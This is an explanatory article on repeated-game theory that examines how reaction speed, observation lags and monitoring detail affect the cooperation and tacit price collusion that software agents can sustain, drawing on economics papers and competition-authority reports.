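# How interaction speed and monitoring granularity change what cooperation AI agents can sustain

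## How reaction speed and observation enter a repeated game

A repeated game is a mathematical model of agents who face the same choice many times and can remember what the others did. Economists use it to explain how rival firms keep prices high without a written agreement. It applies just as well to AI agents that set prices, place bids or divide up work and repeatedly meet the same counterparts. They differ from people, and from one another, in how fast they can react and how much detail they can see of each other's behaviour. Both differences change how much cooperation the agents can sustain.

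Cooperation here means joint behaviour that gives every agent a higher payoff than they would get if each acted in its own interest in a single round. The term is neutral, so two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating, even though their customers lose. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no explicit agreement and keep prices high only because each expects the other to punish a price cut.

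### The prisoner's dilemma as a stream of payoffs

The smallest model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. According to Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood posed it in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners the same year. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these numbers familiar, and later works such as *Reactive Strategies* (2014) use them. Defecting gives an agent more whatever the other does, 5 against 3 or 1 against 0, so two self-interested agents who meet once get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The usual definition, set out in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), also requires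 that mutual cooperation give each agent more than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average only 2.5 with these numbers.

A round has no particular length, so rounds are awkward for studying speed. Friedman and Oprea avoided this problem in their laboratory by letting a game run for 60 seconds. Subjects could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and they earned points at a rate that depended on both players' current choices. This is called a flow payoff, and a payoff of 3 now means 3 points per second. A defector earns 5 points per second for as long as the other agent keeps cooperating, and speed changes how long that lasts.

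Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount rate, r, measures how fast their weight falls per second of real time, so a point earned s seconds from now is worth e^(−rs) points now. The rate includes the chance that the relationship ends. If that chance is 1% in any given second, r is at least about 1% per second, and the agents can expect roughly another 100 seconds together. Models with rounds instead use a discount factor, which is the weight of the next round relative to the current one and can be interpreted as the probability that there will be a next round.

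A trigger strategy gives the other agent a reason to cooperate now for the sake of that future. An agent using one cooperates until a defection appears and then stops. Under the harshest version, the grim trigger, it never cooperates again. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives two conditions for any such threat to work. The cheater must lose more from the punishment than it gains by cheating, and carrying out the punishment must be in the punishers' own interest when the time comes. Permanent mutual defection meets the second condition because, once both agents defect, one that went back to cooperating alone would get 0 instead of 1.

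### Speed and detail are different things

"Faster interaction" can mean a shorter period of fixed action, a shorter observation lag or a lower discount rate, which *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) treats separately. Suppose two online shops sell the same product. The period of fixed action is the time during which a shop cannot change its price, which is a day if its software reprices every midnight. The observation lag is the time between a price cut and the moment the rival learns of it. If the rival relies on a weekly market report, the lag can be up to a week, however often the rival can reprice. The discount rate depends on neither, and it falls if the shops expect to keep competing for longer. A lower rate has a similar effect to faster interaction because a shop considering a price cut gives more weight to the rival's retaliation,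 even though the retaliation comes no sooner.

The two delays combine into a total reaction time, t, which runs from the start of a defection to the start of the punishment. How they combine depends on when agents can act. The OECD background note *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) adds the time it takes to detect a deviation to the time it takes to respond. But agents that can act only at the ticks of a shared clock must wait for the next tick. Suppose both shops fix their prices for 10 seconds at a time. A rival punishes a price cut at second 10 whether it learns of the cut after 1 second or after 3. Faster observation therefore doesn't shorten t unless repricing also becomes faster.

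Monitoring granularity is the level of detail in what an agent observes, regardless of when the information arrives. An agent might observe each action or an average, each agent or a group total, exact figures or rounded ones. Ivaldi and colleagues distinguish detail from delay when discussing trade associations that publish industry data. Figures for individual firms make it easier to identify which firm cut its price than industry totals do, but even detailed figures may not help a cartel if they are published long after the event.

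Coarse information need not hurt cooperation by itself. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that when demand is steady, a firm can detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. Agents can still tell from a noiseless group total that somebody defected, which is enough for a strategy of punishing everybody, but they can no longer aim the punishment at the culprit. Averaging over time acts partly as a delay, since agents can detect a one-second defection only when the figure for the whole minute comes out, and rounding can hide a small defection altogether. The basic result about speed assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that every agent sees exactly what the others did.

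### The threshold under perfect monitoring

Payoffs are measured relative to mutual defection, so the punishment payoff is 0. Each agent earns π per second while both cooperate, and an agent that defects while the other still cooperates earns an extra g per second. Both agents play the grim trigger, and a defection goes unpunished for t seconds.

An agent that cooperates for ever collects π per second, which after discounting is worth π/r. An agent that defects collects π + g per second until the punishment starts and nothing after that, which is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−rt))/r. Cooperation holds if the defector's total is no larger. Multiplying both sides by r gives

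(π + g)(1 − e^(−rt)) ≤ π.

Solving for the exponential gives e^(−rt) ≥ g/(π + g), and taking logarithms gives

rt ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

The annex to *Algorithms and Collusion* derives the same inequality for firms, with the competitive profit in place of zero.

The discount rate and the reaction time enter only as a product. Halving the reaction time therefore does exactly what halving the discount rate would do, and an impatient pair of agents that reacts in one second can sustain whatever a pair ten times as patient can sustain with a lag of ten seconds. This is the sense in which Pearce and colleagues call all the changes equivalent under perfect monitoring. (With noisy signals the equivalence breaks down, and faster reaction can make cooperation harder.)

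With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, subtracting the punishment payoff of 1 leaves 4 for the defector and 2 for each cooperator, so π = 2 and g = 2. The threshold is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 1% per second, cooperation can be sustained with reaction times up to about 69 seconds. Cooperating for ever is worth 200 points. Defecting is worth 38 points if the punishment arrives after 10 seconds, 180 after 60 seconds, and 237 after 90 seconds.

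The limit on reaction delay becomes shorter as the number of participants grows. In the market that Ivaldi and colleagues take as their base case, n identical sellers share the profit equally, and a seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes all of it until they respond. The ratio π/g is then 1/(n − 1). The longest delay at which sellers can sustain collusion is 69 seconds for two sellers, as before, 41 for three, about 11 for ten, and only one second for a hundred. The limit never reaches zero, which is why the OECD could conclude that firms in a sufficiently transparent and fast market can always sustain collusion, however many of them there are. Ivaldi and colleagues express the effect of slow repricing in terms of the discount factor. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 if they can change their prices every period, and about 0.93 per period if each price has to stand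 for ten periods.

A rate of 1% per second is very high for ordinary business. If r were only interest at 5% a year, the same two sellers could wait almost 14 years to punish a defection and still collude, and moving from daily to instant repricing would not change what they can sustain. On this model, reacting seconds faster matters where relationships may end within minutes, where many parties share the benefit, or where a defector can gain a lot quickly. Taken literally, the model also implies that collusion is easy for almost any pair of long-lived firms, so if such firms often fail to collude, something other than reaction time must be stopping them.

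### Possible and actual cooperation

Part of the explanation is that the inequality concerns only what agents can sustain, not what they will do. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every reaction time, because defecting is the best reply to an agent that will defect regardless. A family of results known as the folk theorem generalizes this point. In Friedman and Oprea's summary, patient players can support all-out defection, and many other wasteful patterns, as easily as cooperation. Ivaldi and colleagues also note that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but doesn't predict which one will emerge. Large groups face a further difficulty, which the OECD note takes from the economist Reinhard Selten. Each firm would rather stay outside the cartel and profit from the high prices that the others maintain, so the cartel may never form.

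Reaction speed affects the choice between equilibria by changing how risky it is to cooperate. In the same example, an agent might expect its partner either to play the trigger strategy or to defect from the start. If it cooperates with a defector, it loses 1 point per second, relative to mutual defection, until it reacts. With a reaction time of 60 seconds, it loses 45 points in total, while cooperating with a willing partner earns only about 20 points more than exploiting it (200 against 180). The agent should therefore cooperate only if it thinks the chance of a willing partner is 70% or more. With a reaction time of 10 seconds, the loss is less than 10 points and the advantage is 162, so a chance of 6% is enough. Cooperation is possible in both cases because both reaction times are below the 69-second threshold, but it is much less risky when the agent reacts faster.

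*Algorithms and Competition* (2017), by OECD competition specialists Antonio Capobianco and Pedro Gonzaga, describes a similar effect among firms. A firm that wanted to propose a price rise without talking to its rivals once had to raise its own price and lose customers until the rivals noticed. A program can raise a price for a few seconds, see whether anyone follows, and reverse the increase before buyers react.

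A known end date is another obstacle to cooperation. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cutting the reaction time just adds rounds to this chain of reasoning. Friedman and Oprea draw on work by Roy Radner from 1986 to explain why agents might cooperate anyway. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that plays the trigger strategy and plans to defect only in the final round earns at most 3 points less over the whole game than if it had timed its defection perfectly. That is at most 0.3 points a round over 10 rounds and 0.003 over 1,000. Faster reaction fits more rounds into the same amount of time, so agents that ignore very small losses have less reason to defect early.

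Early evidence suggests caution in assuming that real behaviour follows this theory. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told people that they were playing against a computer programmed with the grim trigger, which removed all doubt about what the partner would do. Only 1 to 3% of the subjects behaved exactly as rational choice predicts, and only 3 to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that players can cooperate despite observation lags if they wait long enough before responding, but *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) notes that the proof shows only that such cooperation is possible, not what delays do in practice.

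### What changes when the agents are software

The inequality does not account for effects on anyone outside the game. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for two firms that bid high or low on a series of projects, where cooperation means that the client overpays. If two delivery robots that can yield or push ahead at a narrow doorway have the same payoffs, everyone wants them to cooperate. The threshold is 69 seconds in both cases. Shorter reaction times therefore help both the robots and the bidders, and an overseer who slows agents down to break up collusion weakens useful cooperation by the same mechanism.

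Software shortens both delays that make up t. A shop with printed price tags needs time and labour to change a price, whereas an online seller's program can change one in seconds and keep watching rivals between changes. Capobianco and Gonzaga describe firms that independently program their algorithms to collect market data, monitor rivals' prices and retaliate automatically against a discount. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, also lists among the risks in *AI and collusion* (2026) algorithms that follow a price leader and punish deviations without any human communication. This use of software predates the current generation of AI. Friedman and Oprea open with a computerised fare system that let US airlines in the early 1990s adjust their own prices rapidly and monitor their rivals'.

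Even so, t does not fall to zero, because programs need time to compute. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* models this with a game that lasts for a fixed length of time, in which the number of rounds depends on how quickly the agents can compute. r also rises, because an agent that exists for one short task, or that its owner may replace tomorrow, has a shorter future with its partners than a firm does. If software cuts the reaction time to a tenth and the expected life of the relationship also falls to a tenth, the product rt does not change.

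Continuous observation can also be inaccurate. The OECD note describes a prototype that used phone cameras to read price boards at petrol stations. In a test on 52 images, the program found the board 92.3% of the time and read the prices correctly in 87.7% of those cases. A rival that relied on it would see prices almost immediately but misread about one in eight of the boards it found. Under a grim trigger, a single misreading that looked like a price cut would end cooperation permanently.

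## Theory when agents see each other through noise

The misread price board is a false alarm, and agents that watch each other through noisy signals cannot avoid false alarms altogether. They can react less harshly than the grim trigger or wait for stronger evidence. But if they never punished honest accidents, they would rarely punish defections either, so they have to accept some undeserved punishments. How many depends on how good their evidence is when they decide whether to punish, and faster interaction often makes that evidence worse.

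### The cost of false alarms

Pearce and colleagues established this with a model in which two partners cannot see each other's actions, only a shared noisy signal that depends on both. As in the previous section, each partner gets π while both cooperate, a lone defector gets an extra g, and both get 0 under mutual defection. At the end of each period the partners apply a test to the signal. The test raises an alarm with probability p if both cooperated and q if one of them defected. The likelihood ratio, l, is q/p, so l = 3 means that a defection makes an alarm three times as probable.

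An alarm costs each partner an amount D of future payoff. This could be a spell of mutual defection, or a small chance of permanent mutual defection. A partner who defects for one period gains g and raises its expected punishment by (q − p)D, so deterrence requires

(q − p)D ≥ g.

Punishment hurts both partners, so they do best to set D no higher than necessary, at g/(q − p). Even if nobody ever defects, alarms still go off with probability p, and the expected loss per period is pD = gp/(q − p), which simplifies to g/(l − 1). The best payoff that partners can reach when both suffer the same punishment is therefore

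π − g/(l − 1).

With π = g = 1, each partner gets 0.9 of a possible 1 when the test has l = 11 and 0.5 when it has l = 3. At l = 2, false alarms eliminate the benefit of cooperating.

The discount rate is not in this formula, but it limits D, which cannot exceed the total future value of the cooperation that the partners could lose. Patient partners have more to lose, so they can use a test that rarely goes off but gives strong evidence when it does. A lower discount rate therefore always expands the possibilities for cooperation in the model. Shorter periods and faster reports also change l, and Pearce and colleagues prove that both reduce the cooperation partners can sustain when the discount rate is low.

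### Accidents and discoveries

Suppose two agents jointly maintain a server. Outages arrive at random, at an average rate of λ = 1 per day if both work carefully and μ = 3 per day if one cuts corners. An outage is a bad-news signal because defection makes outages more frequent. Take π = g = 1 per day and a discount rate of 0.1 per day.

If the agents can change their behaviour at any moment, each decision covers a very short period, in which two outages almost never occur. A single outage is therefore the only usable alarm, and l is μ/λ, or 3. The best payoff is 0.5, which the agents reach by ending cooperation with a probability of 10% after each outage, so cooperation lasts ten days on average. More patience would let them use a lower probability and cooperate for longer, but they would still lose half the value, because l stays at 3. Cooperation is possible only if g is below (μ − λ)π/(r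 + λ), about 1.8 here.

Now suppose each agent can change its level of care only once a day. A defection lasts a full day and brings a larger gain, but the agents can count the day's outages before judging whether one of them defected. Five or more outages occur on 0.4% of days when both are careful and on 18% of days when one is not. A count of five or more is therefore evidence of defection with a likelihood ratio of about 50. At the same discount rate as before, the agents can reach a payoff of 0.98. They do better when they change course less often because they have more evidence for each decision.

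The difference is starker with good-news signals. Suppose the agents search for software bugs instead, and find three a day if both work hard and one a day if one of them slacks. Slacking makes discoveries less likely, so the agents can only punish when they find nothing. A day without a discovery has a probability of 5% if both work and 37% if one slacks, so the likelihood ratio l is 7.4 and the best payoff is 0.84. An hour without a discovery has a probability of 88% if both work and 96% if one slacks. That lowers l to 1.09, and the loss from false alarms would be more than eleven times the value of cooperating.

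In this example, the agents can cooperate only if periods last at least about eight hours, however patient they are. The upper limit is the perfect-monitoring threshold from the previous section, which is 6.9 days here. The best period therefore lies between the two, and a graph of cooperation against speed is shaped like an upside-down U.

Good news and bad news can come from the same activity. For a shop that sees its individual sales, each sale is good news, because sales become rarer when a rival secretly discounts. A customer mentioning the rival's discount is bad news. The theory predicts that as repricing gets faster, shops can still sustain cooperation by reacting to what customers report, but not by reacting to missing sales.

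### Releasing results in batches

Pearce and colleagues also consider what happens if the agents act as often as before but learn the results later. Each round of the partnership ends in success or failure, and failure is more likely after a defection. The agents learn the results in batches, once every t rounds. If they are patient enough, the payoff lost to imperfect monitoring falls to 1/t of its former size, and the best payoff becomes π − g/(t(l − 1)).

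Suppose a round fails with probability 0.2 if both partners cooperate and 0.6 if one defects, which makes l = 3. With immediate reports and π = g = 1, the best payoff is 0.5. With a report every four rounds, the partners can agree to punish only if all four rounds failed. This happens to partners who both cooperate with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A single defection in any round triples the probability to 0.48%. To deter defection, the punishment must be large enough that this increase of 0.32 percentage points outweighs the gain of 1 from defecting. Cooperating partners then lose an expected 0.5, the same as with immediate reports, but they lose it once per four-round block instead of once per round, so the payoff rises to 0.875.

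A single threat deters defection in all four rounds because each partner, in every round, must consider that the other three may all have failed. If they have, its behaviour in that round determines whether the punishment comes. Defecting more than once doesn't help. A partner that defects in all four rounds gains 4 but raises the probability of punishment to 13%, about 80 times what it would be if the partner were honest, so the expected loss is ten times the gain.

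Delaying reports can also make cooperation possible where immediate reports would prevent it. At l = 1.5, false alarms from immediate reports would lower the partners' payoff by 2 per round, which is more than cooperation is worth. A four-round delay cuts this loss to 0.5 and leaves a payoff of 0.5.

The scheme works only if nobody learns the results early. If the partners saw a success in the first round, or could work it out from their own earnings, they would know that four failures could no longer happen, and both would defect for the rest of the block. The partners must also be very patient, because a punishment that comes so rarely has to be very severe. With the failure rates above, immediate reporting works with a discount factor of at least about 0.83 per round, while the four-round delay needs about 0.997, so short-lived partnerships would gain nothing from the delay.

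### Prices that move continuously

Market prices usually drift up and down rather than changing through separate events, as with outages and discoveries. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* shows that this kind of noise is worse for fast agents than bad-news events are. In the model, two firms choose how much of an identical product to produce. Neither sees the other's output, but both see the market price, which depends on total output and on random shocks that accumulate continuously, without jumps. The firms want to keep the price high by restricting output, but each is tempted to produce a little more than agreed. As the time between output decisions shrinks to zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the competitive level.

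Evidence of cheating weakens as firms make decisions more often. Suppose that overproducing for a whole day lowers the day's average price by one standard deviation of the noise. Suppose also that, even with the harshest punishment available, deterring a day of cheating requires that it raise the probability of a price war by ten percentage points. Firms that decide once a day can achieve this by starting a price war when the price falls 2.2 standard deviations below its expected level. Honest firms then suffer a price war by mistake about once in 73 days. The same deterrence requires a false alarm every three or four days if firms decide every 14 minutes, and between two and three a day if they decide every nine seconds. False alarms become more frequent because the test's likelihood ratio falls from 8.3 to 1.35 and then to 1.04, as noise increasingly swamps the effect of cheating over shorter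 periods.

This collapse doesn't happen when the signals are bad-news events, because a single outage is as informative in a short period as in a long one, though less likely to occur. A small dip in a continuously moving price gives the firms less information the shorter the interval over which they measure it.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz also give a numerical example in which two firms each earn 0.111 under competition and 0.125 if they split the monopoly profit. At an interest rate of 10% a year, firms that adjust output 100 times a year can earn at most 0.113. Firms that adjust about once a year can earn considerably more, but those that adjust much less often earn less again, because each act of cheating then lasts too long. Profit therefore follows the same upside-down U as in the bug-hunting example. This is the theory's most testable claim about speed, and laboratory experiments have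 since tested it.

Collusion fails even when prices are easy to read, as in a version of the model where prices are correlated over time and the price level is enough to tell whether the firms are colluding. The firms know how the past month has gone, but each decision to cheat for the next few seconds has almost no detectable effect of its own.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why fast firms can't pretend to be slow by ignoring the price for a day and judging it only at the end. Halfway through the day, a firm sees how the price is doing. If it has been high, a price war is unlikely and the firm can safely produce more. If it has been low, the firm would rather cut back, but it expects its rival to cut back too and share the cost of avoiding the war. Both firms therefore overproduce from the morning on. The delayed reports helped the partners because they made it impossible to look early,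 and merely deciding not to look doesn't have the same effect. An outside rule that fixed output for a day, or withheld prices until evening, would give the firms a commitment they cannot make themselves.

Punishments that shift profit from one firm to the other, rather than destroying it in a price war, fail here because the price reflects only total output. If a low price makes firm A pay firm B, then B has a reason to overproduce and push the price down. This holds even if the firms can sign contracts for such payments. But the firms can collude when each one's capacity is no larger than the monopoly output. They take turns, with one producing at full capacity and handing its revenue to the idle one. The firm at capacity cannot overproduce, so the payments need only deter the idle firm from producing. Large enough differences between the products would also help, since each firm's price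 would then reveal more about its own output.

The lysine cartel of the 1990s, which sold an amino acid used in animal feed, had much the same problem. Its members first tried to hold a target price. When the price fell, the European firms blamed the American producer ADM, which was overproducing, but nobody could prove it. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and required any company that had sold too much to buy from those that had sold too little. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this removed two of the conditions behind their result, because the new figures were individual rather than total and arrived monthly rather than continuously. One cartel can't test the theory, but strikingly, its members moved to slower information when they could already watch the spot price.

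The result holds when periods shrink while the interest rate stays fixed. If the period stays fixed and the firms become ever more patient, they can approach full collusion, because harsher threats let them use tests far out in the tail of the price distribution, where the likelihood ratio is very high. The same argument also rules out cooperation that does not harm customers, such as cooperation in a team whose members see only their joint output and can adjust their effort at any moment.

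### Evidence that survives high speed

Whether fast agents can cooperate thus depends on what kind of evidence they can get in a short interval. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) gives a general result for two players whose information combines sudden jumps with continuous noise. Jumps can support punishments that destroy value for both players as well as those that transfer it from a suspect to the other player, while continuous noise can support only transfers. Two fast agents who see only a drifting average therefore need a way to tell who is at fault and to compensate the victim. If they can retaliate only by ceasing to cooperate, they need to see discrete events.

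Continuous signals can be more useful than this if defection changes how much they fluctuate. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) studies one long-lived player, such as a firm that could cut quality, facing a series of customers who each buy once. Because customers never return, nobody can punish the firm by rewarding them. The only deterrent is to lower the value of the relationship, as in the partnership above, so the same cost formula applies.

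Over a short interval, a change in the signal's average level is tiny compared with the noise, but a change in the size of the noise can be detected at any speed. Suppose cheating raises the standard deviation by half. Readings then fall more than three of the original standard deviations from the mean 4.6% of the time with cheating and 0.27% of the time without it. This likelihood ratio of 17 is the same whether the interval is an hour or a millisecond. Moving the threshold to four standard deviations raises the ratio to 121. In the limit, the firm can reach full efficiency.

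If cheating makes the signal less volatile instead, readings close to the mean suggest cheating, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed the standard deviation under honest behaviour divided by the standard deviation under cheating. With π = g = 1, honest behaviour that is three times as volatile as cheating gives l = 3 and a payoff of 0.5, and there is no cooperation if it is less than twice as volatile.

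The impossibility result for continuous noise therefore rests on a rather special assumption. Fudenberg and Levine call it a knife-edge because even a small effect of actions on volatility can change the conclusion, at least when the lasting player has just two actions. They also find that, apart from this special case, players can do better when they see an aggregate of many small events than when they see the events one at a time, so a finer view in time is not always more useful. In real markets, an analyst would have to measure case by case whether secret price cuts or shirking make the observed figures more volatile.

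### When agents learn the news at different times

Delayed reports helped the partners because both received the same batch at the same moment. With real observation lags, one agent may learn of a defection after two rounds and another after five, and neither knows what the other has seen. An agent that punishes as soon as it learns of the defection may then look like a defector to a partner that hasn't learned of it yet.

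Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show how patient agents can deal with observation lags. In the simplest case, all news arrives within K rounds. The agents split their relationship into K + 1 separate threads and play them in rotation. If K is 3, there are four threads, and the first consists of rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on. In round 5 an agent responds only to what happened in round 1, which everybody knows by then, and ignores anything it has learned about rounds 2 to 4. Each thread is then an ordinary repeated game without lags.

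The threads require more patient agents, because the next round of the same thread is four rounds away. If cooperation without lags requires a discount factor of 0.5 per round, cooperation with threads requires one whose fourth power is 0.5, or about 0.84.

The agents can ignore fresh news here because the threads are unrelated, so news about round 2 doesn't change what an agent stands to lose in round 5. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms could not ignore it, because in their pooled test the morning's price changed the stakes for the afternoon.

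The method requires a timestamp on each piece of news, so that an agent knows which round it concerns. When lags have no upper limit, or some news never arrives, the threads no longer work perfectly, and Fudenberg and colleagues need additional conditions. For two players, near-perfect signals are enough. In their other model, the players would all see the same noisy signal if there were no lags, and they compare what they have seen through messages that travel much faster than the signals. So irregular lags need not destroy cooperation among sufficiently patient agents, but unlike batched reports they bring no benefit of their own. The threads also require all the agents to use the same rotation, and the proof does not show how independently designed agents would settle on one.

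### How far patience can replace good monitoring

The results so far come from particular kinds of signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that holds for any fixed set of noisy signals, public or private, and any number of players. With δ as the discount factor per round,

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

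The gain is how much more a player would get, on average over the whole game, by switching to another way of acting. Detectability measures how much that switch would change the probabilities of the signals. Formally, it is the variance of a likelihood ratio, which statisticians call the χ²-divergence. The payoff variance is how much the player's payoff varies during play. The formula follows from the idea that a player refrains from a profitable deviation only if its future payoff depends strongly enough on the signals and the signals depend strongly enough on its actions.

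Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. Each player's action produces its own signal, which is correct with a fixed probability. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and 90% accuracy, the formula caps the average payoff at 0.997, barely below the payoff from full cooperation. At 60% accuracy the cap is 0.87. At 55% it is 0.5, but raising the discount factor to 0.99 lifts it to 0.95. Patience can therefore make up for poor monitoring, as long as detectability is not much smaller than 1 − δ. These figures are upper bounds, and the players may not be able to reach them.

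This also explains why the results on fast play depend so much on detail. Halving the length of a round roughly halves both the information in each round and the discounting between rounds, so their ratio stays about the same. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe frequent action as an edge case between the conditions that rule cooperation out and the conditions that guarantee it. When each player has its own noisy signal, even near-continuous play can support cooperation. Unlike the two firms' single market price, separate signals let players shift payoffs away from a suspect without tempting somebody else to cheat. In the fast version of their example, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability to be at least twice the discounting per round, and a ratio of about 340 is sufficient. The proof does not settle whether ratios between 2 and 340 are enough.

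A single shared signal is even weaker in a large group, because each member's action barely changes the noisy total. In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky make this precise for groups in which noise affects each player independently. Cooperation is impossible if the monitoring system's channel capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate. Channel capacity is the most information the system can carry about what players did. A thousand agents sharing one aggregate could therefore cooperate only if the aggregate were very informative or the agents were very patient.

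Cooperation depends on who receives the information as well as how much of it there is. To prove their general limit, Sugaya and Wolitzky compare each game with a "blind game", in which a neutral mediator receives all the signals instead of the players and privately recommends an action to each player in every round. Players in the blind game can sustain everything they could by watching one another, and sometimes more, because players who know less have fewer chances to pick the best moment to cheat. The delayed reports helped for the same reason. So hiding agents' behaviour from one another doesn't by itself prevent collusion, and may make it easier if a common platform still collects the data and advises each agent.

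The table gives the predictions for patient agents who see the same signals at the same time and can punish only by stopping cooperation. For impatient agents, shorter periods can help sustain cooperation even when signals are noisy, because they reduce what a defector gains before anyone can respond.

| Change | Perfect monitoring | Bad-news signals | Good-news signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter period of fixed action | Helps, because punishment can start sooner | Lowers the best payoff, though some cooperation can survive | Ends cooperation once periods are short enough |
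| Shorter observation lag | Helps if agents can act on the news sooner | Lowers the best payoff, because agents pool less evidence | Lowers the best payoff and can end cooperation |
| Finer signals at the same speed | No effect, because agents already see everything | Raise the best payoff by raising the likelihood ratio | Raise the best payoff, but do not prevent the collapse as periods shrink |

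## Theory when one agent is faster than the other

The slowest agent's reaction time limits how well mutual retaliation can sustain cooperation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, two agents can sustain cooperation if each punishes a defection within 69 seconds. Suppose one agent reacts within 1 second and the other needs 100. The fast agent defects because it can exploit the slow one for 100 seconds before it is punished, and making the fast agent even faster would not change this. On this theory, upgrading a firm's pricing software does not help it collude if its rival stays slow.

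Prices can rise even if neither firm remembers or punishes anything, because a firm that knows a faster rival will respond to its price competes less hard from the start.

### Why the slower firm charges more

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found in hourly data that large online retailers reprice at different intervals, then modelled two firms that do so. In their example, two shops with no costs sell similar products. Each shop's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If both set prices at the same moments, each charges 1 and earns 1. This is the competitive price, at which neither shop can gain by changing its price alone.

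If one shop can instead respond instantly while the other fixes its price for the day, the fast shop's most profitable reply to any price is halfway between that price and 1. If the slow shop cuts its price by 0.10, the fast shop cuts by 0.05, and the slow shop wins only half the customers it would have won had the fast shop not responded. This makes price cuts less profitable for the slow shop, so it charges 1.50 and the fast shop charges 1.25. Profits rise to 1.13 for the slow shop and 1.56 for the fast one. If the fast shop can respond for only half the day, the prices are 1.20 and 1.10 and the profits 1.08 and 1.21.

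Neither shop is colluding. The fast shop maximizes its profit at each moment, and the slow shop need not value future profit at all, so the result hardly depends on patience. It does depend on prices being strategic complements, meaning that a firm's best reply to a rival's price cut is to cut its own price, as is usual for competing products. If the best reply were to raise its price, one price would go up and the other down, and the overall effect would be unclear.

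When the slow shop catches up, both prices return to 1. When both shops are slow, a shop would therefore pay up to 21% of its profit to become the fast one. But when both are fast, it would pay up to 8% to become slow again, even though its rival would gain more from the change. Brown and MacKay conclude that firms that can choose how often they set prices will choose different frequencies.

The retaliation model predicts the opposite, that equally fast firms are the best placed to collude. The two predictions are compatible because the firms in Brown and MacKay's model respond only to current prices, which excludes trigger strategies by assumption. When a slow firm upgrades its software, it removes the speed gap that raises prices but also makes collusion easier, and their model cannot show which effect is larger.

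### The coercive equilibrium

The fast shop in this example always undercuts. It would earn more if it could promise not to undercut its rival when the rival sets a high enough price, and threaten to undercut it otherwise. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) work out what happens when a firm writes this promise and threat into its software.

A period in this model is the time between the slow firm's price changes. The speed parameter, α, is the fraction of each period that remains after the fast firm has responded to its rival's new price. Suppose the fast firm can reprice every 15 minutes and the slow firm every hour. Both set prices on the hour, and the fast firm responds 15 minutes later. An undercut by the slow firm goes unanswered for a quarter of the period, so α is 3/4. The fast firm's later chances to reprice don't matter, because its rival's price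 has not changed again.

Two firms that can both reprice at any moment also have an α of 3/4 if the fast one sees its rival's price after 15 minutes and the slow one after an hour. Seeing a rival's price sooner therefore has the same effect as being able to change one's own price more often. Firms can buy large advantages of this kind. One software provider offered a basic version that repriced hourly and a premium version that reacted within 90 seconds. A premium customer competing with a basic one would have an α of about 0.975.

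The commitment parameter, γ, is the probability that the fast firm's pricing rule stays in force for another period, during which the firm cannot override it. A firm that revises its rule about once a month while its rival reprices daily has a γ of about 0.97. The model's results depend on γ multiplied by the firm's discount factor, so commitment is worth little to an impatient firm.

The fast firm chooses two target prices, one for itself and one for its rival, and starts each period at its own target. If the rival has charged its target too, the fast firm leaves its price alone. If not, it switches for the rest of the period to whatever price earns most against the rival's actual price. The slow firm cares only about the current period. It complies if, for every other price it might set,

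profit from complying ≥ (1 − α) × profit before the response + α × profit after it.

The coercive equilibrium is the pair of targets that earns the fast firm the most while satisfying this condition.

In the paper's main numerical example, each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price, again at no cost. Under competition, both charge 1 and earn 0.75. In a cartel, both would charge 2 and earn 1. Suppose α is 3/4 and the fast firm uses the cartel prices as its targets. The slow firm's best deviation is to charge 1.20. It then earns at a rate of 1.32 for 15 minutes, until the fast firm drops to 1.07, and at a rate of 0.76 for the remaining 45. That averages 0.90, less than the 1 it earns by complying. If the fast firm could not respond within the hour, the slow firm could charge 1.33 and earn 1.33. Complying is better for the slow firm when α exceeds about 0.57, which means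 the fast firm responds within about 26 minutes.

When α is 3/4, the fast firm can demand more profit than it would earn at the cartel prices. With full commitment, its best target prices are about 1.81 for itself and 1.94 for its rival, which shift some customers to its cheaper product. The table compares this outcome with the limiting cases.

| Case | Algorithmic firm: price, profit | Rival: price, profit |
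|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, no commitment (competition) | 1.00, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.75 |
| Equal speed, full commitment | 1.14, 0.76 | 1.05, 0.82 |
| Instant response, no commitment | 1.05, 0.82 | 1.14, 0.76 |
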